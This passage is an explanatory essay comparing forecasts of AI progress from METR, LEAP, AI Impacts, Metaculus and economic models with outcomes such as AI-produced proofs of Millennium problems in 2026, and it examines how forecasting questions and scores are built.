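| 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | 14 months (mid-2027) | 24 months (spring 2028) |
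| 80% | 3.1 hours | 5.8 | 23 months (spring 2028) | 40 months (autumn 2029) |

In March 2025, METR originally estimated that the best model's horizon was about an hour and that horizons were doubling every seven months. On that trend, the best model's horizon would have reached just over three hours a year later and 12 hours by spring 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in early 2026, more than a year earlier than projected.

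Part of the apparent acceleration could come from changes in the measurement. METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimates only 14 of the 33 models measured before, although most of the new estimates are within the old margins of error. *METR Time Horizons Now 10x/Year* (2026) puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, but they can't sustain this pace once it takes up a sizeable part of their computing budget.

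METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Few of the tasks are that long, so a handful of successes or failures can move the estimate by many hours. The four-month trend may well have continued since May 2026, but METR would need longer tasks to show it.

Even a perfect extrapolation of METR's trend would predict only when AI could complete tasks of a given length, not when it would make a discovery. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to finish it, and nobody has finished an open problem. On the four-month trend, the best model's horizon in September 2026 would have been about 32 hours, less than a working week. That would not have predicted the result about the Navier–Stokes equations that OpenAI's agents proved that month, which mathematicians had sought for about 90 years.

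### LEAP and the Millennium problems

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI industry professionals every month, along with members of the public and superforecasters, whose past predictions have been unusually accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the forecasts about science that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public made between 18 August and 15 September 2025. They estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by each of three dates. The groups gave similar answers, but individual experts disagreed widely.

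| Forecaster | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert at the 25th percentile | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Expert at the 75th percentile | 20% | 50% | 81% |
| Dan Mayland, a superforecaster | 2% | 40% | 80% |

Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. He was right about the problem and his date was off by about two months, but OpenAI solved it first. One pessimist preferred the view of the Clay Mathematics Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

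Pessimists also pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Several thought the others needed deep conceptual breakthroughs, and that AI would need an entirely new architecture to make them. One specialist wrote that AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but that top mathematicians would find those results very easy. OpenAI's agents did extend a strategy that people had developed, but the result was not easy for mathematicians, since those who had worked on the strategy for years had not completed the proof.

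The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains Mayland's figures in the table. He gave the most weight to Hassabis's statement, which is why his forecast for 2030 was twice the panel's. His forecast for 2027 was very low because the Clay Institute waits two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize, so a prize by the end of 2027 would have required a solution published by the end of 2025. In the one previous case, the wait had stretched to seven years.

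LEAP's question has not formally resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) requires credible reports by the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution for the answer to be "Yes". If AI only assisted, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Without credible reports, the answer is "No".

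The Clay Mathematics Institute has come close to making such a report. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the problem apparently settled, three days after OpenAI released its proof. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) followed in December, after Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The question's wording doesn't mention the prize, so the forecasters who run LEAP could accept a statement from the institute before the two years are up. If they wait for the prize, as Mayland assumed they would, the answer for 2027 will be "No", even though the mathematics was finished more than a year before the deadline.

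Forecasters often use the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If the answer is "No", the median expert's 10% scores 0.01, while someone who gave 90% because they correctly expected a proof in 2026 gets a much worse score of 0.81.

The panel's 2030 forecast is the better one to compare with what happened in mathematics. On Mayland's reading, a prize by the end of 2030 requires a published solution by the end of 2028, about 3.3 years after the survey. If the median expert's 20% was spread evenly over that period, the chance of a solution in the first year was about 7%. If panellists ignored the two-year rule, that chance was about 4%. OpenAI announced its proof just under a year after the survey closed.

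OpenAI's staff were surprised too. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the researcher Noam Brown on the decision to try all six remaining problems: "We didn't expect it to solve any." The company knew far more about its model than the panel did, so it is hard to blame the panel much for missing this.

### Coding, AGI and medicines

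In November and December 2025, LEAP's experts predicted scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Their median forecast for the best score was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, as experts and superforecasters had done in an earlier study of MATH and two other benchmarks.

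The forecast may have missed by less than it seems. A reader pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, four more than any one of those models but only two more than the group. An easier set of problems could have produced some of this gain, but a slightly easier set can't fully explain why a gain that experts had expected to take five years came early.

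The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May 2026, gives a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours for METR's longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. METR published its figure of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview while panellists were still answering. Experts gave models an even chance of reaching eight hours at 80% reliability by 2030, and superforecasters gave the same chance for 2028. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from three, and METR's trend would reach it between October 2026 and February 2027, depending on the doubling time.

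The same panellists expected AGI much later. LEAP's definition requires a commercial system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

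These dates are compatible with the much nearer ones for coding. An AI system could prove several famous theorems and write most of a company's software, yet still not meet LEAP's definition because it did badly in a single occupation. So the early arrival of the Navier–Stokes proof is only weak evidence against a date of 2050.

Panellists revised their views only slightly. They estimated twice, nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

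In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 1.6% of sales of recently approved drugs in the United States in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters gave 45% for 2040, one of the few cases where they expected more from AI than experts did. At the time, regulators had not approved any AI-discovered drug. Drugs that succeed take an average of 10.5 years from the start of human trials to approval, so these forecasts would take years to test even if AI's ability to design molecules improved enormously in 2026. AI-discovered molecules have done unusually well in the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, succeeding 80–90% of the time. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, they have succeeded about 40% of the time, roughly the same as other drugs.

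### What does 23% mean?

LEAP's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and does about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs. It rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, so scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes.

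Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid-progress scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of that scenario.

Critics objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, you expect 90% of the panel to say so, and if it isn't, 5%. The vote share you expect is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5% = 56%, and the most likely share is about 90%. Neither is your 60%, and nobody can work out your belief from the reported share alone. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute accepted the point and changed its wording, so the report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

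Critics also complained that the slow scenario already involves a great deal of progress and that there was no slower option. One of the institute's researchers replied that the question asked for the "best matching" scenario, so a panellist who expects no progress at all can still choose "slow" as the nearest. This is a fair defence of the question, but in the results that panellist looks the same as one who expects AI to do half of all freelance programming.

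The scenarios were also hard to apply by December 2026 because fields had progressed at different speeds. AI had already gone beyond the slow scenario in mathematics, four years early, but household robots had not. A panellist in 2030 may have to decide whether an advance such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis outweighs the failure of robots at chores such as loading a dishwasher.

### AI Impacts' surveys

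AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, has surveyed much larger numbers of AI researchers, whom it finds through their papers at leading conferences. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when every occupation would be fully automatable. These are the years by which researchers, taken together, gave each an even chance:

| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
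|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | About 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast for tasks hardly changed over six years, then became 13 years earlier the following year. ChatGPT's release between the last two surveys probably explains much of the change. Researchers apparently revised their views when they saw a striking product, although steady progress had led up to it.

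The gap between the last two columns is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every occupation. Yet in the 2023 survey, the forecast date for occupations is 69 years later than the one for tasks. AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to one question or the other, so the difference must come mostly from the wording, not from who answered. Researchers also give later dates when asked for the chance that something will happen within a certain number of years than when asked how many years it will take to reach a certain chance.

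Shifts of this size make the surveys a poor guide to the exact date of any threshold, but they are more useful for checking what researchers expected of specific tasks. In 2016, researchers thought AI would write good high-school essays by 2026, and language models did so several years early. They also expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, around 2050. Systems that had won Olympiad gold medals by 2025 and proved open conjectures in 2026 have almost certainly passed that level, about 25 years earlier than forecast.

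Another milestone was for AI to routinely prove, on its own, theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, which researchers expected around 2060. AI Impacts' definition of the milestone included choosing which theorems to prove. That part may still be unmet, because people chose the famous problems that AI solved in 2026.

### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions into one forecast, with more weight on recent ones. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Both update continuously, whereas a survey soon goes out of date.

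In August 2020, Metaculus user isinlor (2020) posted the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* By November 2025, 230 forecasters together gave AI a 38% chance. On a related question about when the next solution would come, the median forecast among 61 forecasters was September 2031, and the middle half of their distribution ran from October 2028 to February 2036. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, five years before the median and two years before the start of that range. Another 21 forecasters had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059, 33 years later than Alpöge's proof.

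Forecasts on a stricter question became less accurate over time. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the result. In January 2025 the median forecast was December 2033, with a 39% chance of it happening before 2030. By June 2026, less than three months before OpenAI's proof, the median had moved back to December 2035 and the chance had fallen to 27%.

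Only 14 to 20 people had made predictions, so one or two newcomers could have moved the median by years. The forecast also isn't wrong yet. OpenAI's staff moved agents between problems and passed on the best ideas, so the question's administrators might decide the system didn't operate independently. Journals can also take years to review a long proof.

Prediction markets on this subject have given reason for caution. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, a question on whether AI would be credited with solving a Millennium problem by June 2025 resolved "No". Its description omits P versus NP and lists "the Diophantine Equation", which isn't one of the problems. Questions about Navier–Stokes need particular care because the Clay Institute's official problem allows an outside force to push the fluid. A trader who bet against a solution because they expected nobody to find a blowup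 without such a force could have lost the bet even if that expectation was correct.

### Models of automation

Surveys and markets collect opinions without requiring a theory of how AI progresses. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built an economic model to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020.

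Davidson's model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in algorithms. An algorithm that needs half as much computing power for the same result counts as a doubling. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, this would take four years. But growth could speed up, because AI that can do 20% of the tasks attracts investment and helps design chips and algorithms. If growth rose to a hundredfold a year halfway through, the second half would take one year instead of two, for a total of three.

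Davidson's median was also three years. He put the chance of less than one year at about 25% and the chance of less than ten years at about 80%. His main point, that the last 80% could come quickly, depends heavily on the factor of 10,000. If the factor were 100, a tenfold yearly increase would reach it in two years even with no acceleration.

Nobody can say how accurate the estimate is, because nobody measures the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate. Anthropic's finding that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research does not show that the period in Davidson's estimate has begun, because the finding covers one kind of work at one company and people still supervise that work.

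The AI Futures Project relies more on METR's time horizons. In its scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher in August. The scenario described one plausible future, and several of its writers had later median dates. In December 2025 the group's new model put full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model, largely because the team expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. In April 2026, after faster growth in time horizons, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

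The group admirably changes its dates in public, but swings of a year or more within months show how sensitive such dates are to their inputs. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) mentions a simplified version of the model by one of METR's researchers. Its central estimate for nearly complete automation of AI research was around 2032. None of these dates has passed, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have had an automated coder in the summer of 2026.

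### Forecasts that depend on test results

A government or company can learn from a forecast date what to expect, but not which evidence should change its mind. In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how their forecasts would change if AI systems reached certain results. The main question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be at least three times the earlier pace.

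The median expert gave the threefold speed-up a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, while the experts' median hardly moved, to 20.5%. Neither group's forecast would have changed much if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected that by 2027. Experts thought the speed-up more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained doubtful.

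The two groups' disagreement about AI's abilities was therefore mostly about whether it would become able to do long projects, which a test could settle. They disagreed much more about the consequences. The experts' median probability for each of four extreme events, such as the world's energy consumption doubling or halving in a year, was above 18%, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Learning that progress had tripled did not close the gap. There were only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing a few of them could have changed these medians a great deal.

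The last two-year period that counts begins at the start of 2027. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, but it used benchmark scores rather than effective compute and a different baseline period, so its estimate is only roughly comparable to the threefold threshold. If progress across the field ran at twice the 2018–2024 pace in 2027, it would have to run at four times that pace in 2028 to average three times over the two years. That seems unlikely, but less unlikely than it would have seemed in 2025.

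### Early in mathematics, late elsewhere

Recent forecasters mostly underestimated progress on precisely stated problems whose solutions a computer could check. The forecasts in this table are for different kinds of events, so the sizes of their errors aren't comparable.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the best Putnam entrants (AI Impacts, 2016) | About 2050 | Almost certainly by 2026 |
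| A 12-hour time horizon (METR's seven-month trend, 2025) | Spring 2027 | Early 2026 |
| 33% on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems (LEAP, 2025) | End of 2030 | Soon after the survey |
| Next Millennium problem solved (Metaculus, 2025) | September 2031 | Proof in September 2026; prize undecided |
| Computers prove an important new theorem (Simon and Newell, 1958) | By 1968 | Decades late |
| AI better than radiologists (Hinton, 2016) | By 2021 | Hospitals still rely on radiologists |

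Other forecasts were too optimistic, as the last two rows show. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who helped to found AI research, expected a computer to prove an important theorem and become chess champion within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because he expected AI to outperform them within about five years. Reading scans is a well-defined task, but radiologists also do work that a test on scans doesn't measure, and hospitals have to be able to trust the system.

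Several thresholds remain unmet. AI has not produced a widely accepted new framework in physics, and nobody has shown that it can replace a company's coders or choose research questions as well as good scientists do. Few forecasters gave precise dates for these thresholds, so forecasting errors are harder to count. Judging forecasters only on resolved questions would reveal mostly underestimates of AI progress, because events that happen sooner than expected resolve first. If AI takes until 2045 to meet a threshold that people expected it to meet in 2035, the error won't be visible for years.

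An early surprise is some evidence that a forecaster was wrong, but less than it seems. Even when a forecaster is well calibrated, events they give a 7% chance happen about 7% of the time. Suppose that before September 2026 you were 80% sure that the LEAP panel's implied 7% chance of a Millennium solution within a year was right, and 20% sure that it should have been 50%. The proof multiplies the odds of the second possibility relative to the first by about seven, so your confidence in the panel's estimate should fall from 80% to 36%. That is a large drop, but it still leaves a good chance that the estimate was reasonable.

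The other surprises add less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. Mathematics scores, coding scores and time horizons all rose partly because the same models got better at reasoning, so a forecaster who underestimated that improvement would underestimate all three. LEAP's forecasts of drug sales, electricity use and driverless taxis will be a better test of its experts, because these depend on trials, power plants and regulators as well as on better models.
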